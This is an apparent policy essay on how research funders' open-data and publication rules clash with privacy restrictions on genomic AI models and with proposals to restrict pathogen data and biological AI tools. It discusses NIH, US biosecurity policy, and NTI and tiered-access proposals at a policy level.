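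Opting out of open-data rules seems to be common where anyone has counted. In the early years of Horizon 2020, the predecessor of Horizon Europe, the Commission ran an open-data pilot, and about a third of the projects in the subject areas it covered opted out. Some wanted to protect intellectual property or privacy, and others expected to produce no data. The rule on papers had no opt-out, but a 2021 review for the Commission found that about 83% were openly available. The NIH does not appear to publish a comparable figure. It reported in 2026 that its staff had evaluated over 1,100 data plans and found most of them acceptable, at once or after minor revisions, but it did not report how many limited sharing. Neither funder's standard terms contain anything like DARPA's requirement to publish everything a team builds.

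### Models trained on people's genomes

The NIH's most detailed restrictions protect people who gave their DNA to research. Scientists must apply to use these data, which are held in controlled-access repositories, describe their project and agree not to pass on the data or anything derived from them. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), an NIH notice issued on 28 March, applied this agreement to AI models. Generative models trained on the data, and their weights, now count as derivatives. Scientists may continue to train such models if the NIH has approved that use. They may share a model only with collaborators who also have approval to use the data, and they must delete it when the project closes, although they can ask to renew the project.

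The NIH is worried that models can memorise and reproduce parts of their training data. An attacker who already has somebody's genome may also be able to work out whether a model trained on it, because models tend to fit the examples they trained on better than new ones. If the data came from a study of people with schizophrenia, this could reveal a diagnosis. Nobody can change a leaked genome, and relatives share much of it.

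Two months later, the NIH issued its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), in which it called the restriction a temporary pause and asked how developers could prevent leaks. Comments closed in July 2025. In December the NIH proposed broader changes to its genomic policy, which were still under consideration in mid-November 2026. The pause on sharing models appeared to still be in force then, more than 19 months after it began.

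The pause applies to every generative model trained on these data, however small the risk. Even a team that trains its model with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can influence the result, may not be free to release it. The pause was reasonable as an emergency measure because the NIH had no agreed test for leakage. It becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts, since teams have little reason to work on protecting privacy if that does not change what they may share.

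### One grant, two rules

Suppose a university team with an NIH grant trains a generative model on controlled-access genomes from 50,000 people. The team submits a paper to a journal that will publish it only if they release the model's weights.

| Stage | Rule that prevails | Who can make an exception | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying for the grant | the data-sharing policy, which allows legal limits | NIH staff who review the plan | the team says it will not release the model and cites the data agreement |
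| Getting the genomes | the data agreement | the NIH committee that controls access | approval, if the team has described the training |
| Peer review | the data agreement | the NIH, in writing, or the journal, by dropping its demand | reviewers see code and results but no weights |
| Publication | the data agreement for the weights, the public access policy for the paper | the journal's editors | a free paper without weights, or a rejection |
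| End of the project | the data agreement | the NIH, by renewing the project | the team deletes the model |

The data agreement takes priority because the team has already signed it, while the team can still avoid the journal's rule by withdrawing the paper. If the team breaches the agreement, it could lose access to the genomes.

Confidential review does not solve the problem here, though it would have met part of the objection to the AlphaFold 3 paper. Even a reviewer approved to use the same data could not receive the weights, because the notice allows sharing only with collaborators, and a collaborator should not review the paper. The team could publish its training code and identify the datasets, so that other approved scientists could retrain the model. It could also release a second model trained on genomes whose donors had agreed to open sharing. Most editors would probably accept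 either, much as the Nature journals accept privacy as a reason for withholding code. An editor who applied the rule literally would have to reject the paper, and the team could do nothing about it.

If a model is deleted and a reader finds a suspicious result two years after the grant ends, nobody can check the original, and retraining may not produce quite the same model.

This is a coordination failure between two sensible rules. The journal wants readers to be able to test the model, and the NIH wants donors to stay anonymous. Neither goal requires putting the weights on a public website. The NIH already accepts a middle option for imputation servers, which fill gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing them with a large reference set. Users upload their data to a secure server and get results without seeing the reference genomes. In its December proposals, NIH (2025) asked whether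 approved scientists should be allowed to run such servers themselves, if the servers are protected against attack and a federal agency funds or operates them. A similar server for generative models would let reviewers and readers test a model without downloading it, but it would help the team only if journals accepted this access in place of the weights.

### American rules on dangerous biology since May 2025

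Privacy rules protect the people in a dataset, but misuse usually endangers people outside the study, who never signed a consent form. The American government has dealt with misuse mainly by deciding which experiments to fund.

In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a germ or toxin more harmful, for example by helping it spread or evade a vaccine. The order also called for a new policy. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, replaced the 2024 rules on dual-use biology and the earlier policies behind them. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Work that might produce a dangerous result needs a recommendation from an independent review body, and the review should take no more than 90 days. Scientists who break the rules, and their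 institutions, can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The ban does not cover purely computational research, even when the software designs new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern takes part. The policy does apply when scientists plan to make an organism that a computer model has designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. The 2024 rules had at least encouraged universities to oversee risky computer models themselves.

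An NIH-funded team could train a model to design more transmissible viruses without the review that laboratory work on the same viruses would need. The NIH's data policy would still encourage the team to share its training data, and a journal might require it to release the model's weights.

The new policy gives funders some influence over publication. Scientists whose work might be dangerous have to write a plan for reducing the risk, which can include telling a journal about the research before they submit the manuscript. If the journal asks, they must describe any restrictions the grant places on information. The government suggests that journals review such papers more strictly, but doesn't require it. The policy could have helped in 2011, when the journals and the US government dealt with the bird-flu details only after the papers had been written. It will help less if only some journals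 ask, because authors can then submit to one that doesn't.

None of this was fully working by November 2026. The NIH had until 17 November to explain how it would apply the policy, and work it had flagged as potentially dangerous was still on hold in mid-November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the hold will last until the agency has set its own requirements.

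Funders can also set rules for turning designs into physical material. In November 2026 the NIH told grant holders that from July 2027 they must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, and that from October 2027 the same rule will apply to machines that make DNA. This is in line with Baker and Church's argument for controlling manufacture and leaving methods open, but the rule applies only to people who spend federal money.

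### Restricting a small part of pathogen data

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) propose in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* that governments control the data used to train AI models. The proposal grew out of a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting. A longer paper by several of the same people, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out five levels of data. The restrictions would apply only to newly created data.

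| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | open |
| 1 | general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | managed access, with a record of who used the data |
| 2 | how viruses that could cause animal pandemics move to new hosts, survive outdoors or escape detection | a check of each user's identity |
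| 3 | how viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and drugs | approval of each use, on a secure system |
| 4 | which changes make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | screening in advance, on a secure system |

The evidence for controlling data comes from models whose developers left viruses out of the training data. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses after its developers removed viral proteins. For the same reason, Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. Some of the people behind the proposal then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and at identifying variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity.

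That experiment shows how one party can undo another's caution. Evo 2's developers withheld a capability by leaving out the data, but the model's weights and the missing data were both public, so anyone with enough skill could combine them. *The time window before biological AI spreads* draws a related lesson, that developers who test a model during an embargo should allow for what it could do once somebody adds more data.

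The proposal gives the strictest protection to experimental results that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, because its supporters think models need these results to learn the most dangerous skills. They acknowledge that this is an assumption. But several existing models predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone. If sequences turn out to be enough to teach models those skills, the levels of protection would need revising, though many viral sequences are already public.

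*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes that the US Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the classification rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting any, a committee would check the result within a guaranteed time, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also apply to privately funded scientists, whom grant conditions cannot reach. If only NIH grant holders had to restrict their data, a company or foundation could pay for the same experiment and post the results. The paper allows for the NIH to start alone if Congress is slow, but argues against leaving it in charge, because an agency that pays for most of the research may not judge its risks objectively.

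### What NTI asks of funders

NTI's January 2026 framework sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk and recommends full public release only for the lowest, such as a program that predicts whether two proteins will bind. At the highest level, which includes models trained on dangerous pathogens and checked against new experiments, only identified users with a specific project would get a copy. Developers can admit more people if they offer a tool only through an API, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, because the tool then needs only the checks for the next lower risk level.

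NTI wants funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow the access rules, finance new platforms where none exist, and support the development of standard licences, risk tests and methods of checking users. These requests are useful, since small laboratories told NTI that hosting fees, legal work and staff time were serious obstacles.

NTI's interviewees also said that most scientific journals and many funders require open data and tools. Several reported having to negotiate with publishers over what to release. In its three recommendations to funders, NTI does not ask them to change their own sharing conditions. A funder could follow all of NTI's advice, pay for a secure platform, and still require the same team to publish its data under the terms of its grant. The simplest remedy would be for funders to count a deposit on an approved platform as full compliance with the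 duty to share.

### Has any funder adopted them?

No public funder appears to have adopted either proposal. The closest equivalent is the platform on which CEPI, the vaccine funder, plans to share its own biological AI tools.

The NIH has been moving in a different direction on pathogens. Its draft policy of December 2025 would require access controls for many kinds of human data, including genomes, proteins and images of the face, unless the donor had explicitly agreed to open sharing and the risk was very low. Repositories would review each request in advance, confirm the applicant's identity and restrict sharing with listed countries. Asking users to register would not be enough. But the draft does not apply to projects that produce only non-human data, and it would remove non-human genomes from the older genomic policy. New data on a dangerous virus would therefore fall under the general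 policy, whose goal is as much sharing as is appropriate.

The NIH would therefore control access to a volunteer's DNA more strictly than access to measurements of how mutations help a virus infect people. The draft is meant to protect people in studies, so this difference does not imply that the agency considers viruses safe. The system the NIH is building for human data would still do most of what the pathogen proposal needs at its middle levels. To use it, the NIH would have to add misuse to the draft's criteria for deciding which other data need controls. Those criteria currently cover legal limits, sensitive information and the risk of identifying people.

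### The case against more exceptions

Supporters of open science have good reasons to distrust new exceptions. Taxpayers have paid for the data, other scientists need them to find mistakes, and restrictions tend to outlast their justification, as may be happening with the pause on genomic models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* reports that the NIH committees controlling access to human genomic data can take months, that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. Supporters of the paper's proposal want to address these problems with deadlines, an appeal body and a narrow scope. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped write the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post pathogen data of concern where "no one can track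 who downloads it".

One person NTI interviewed thought some scientists might refuse to identify themselves for tracking, fearing that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. The records would be safer with an independent body than with the agency that awards the grants.

Career incentives also favour openness. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic who sits on promotion committees, notes that universities took years to credit open-source software and that most committees still would not recognise a restricted release as a contribution. The NTI proposals would help with the cost of hosting a model but would not help its maker get promoted. Funders could change these incentives more easily than anyone else by including restricted releases in the results they ask grant applicants to report.

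Outbreaks are the hardest case for data access controls. Bloomfield and colleagues would let expert panels lift restrictions when a disease is spreading. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* argues that in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how serious the new virus was, and might not yet have convened. Vaccine makers then needed data on how the virus's spike protein attaches to human cells, the kind of data that the proposal would place on its upper levels of restriction.

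Under Horizon Europe, the funder can require grant holders to open their results immediately in a public emergency. A rule restricting pathogen data could have a similar provision that took effect automatically, ending the restrictions on a virus's data as soon as a national health agency reported an unexplained cluster of cases. Vaccine makers would then not have to wait for a committee to decide, but some data would become public because of outbreaks that turned out to be minor, and nobody could withdraw it afterwards.
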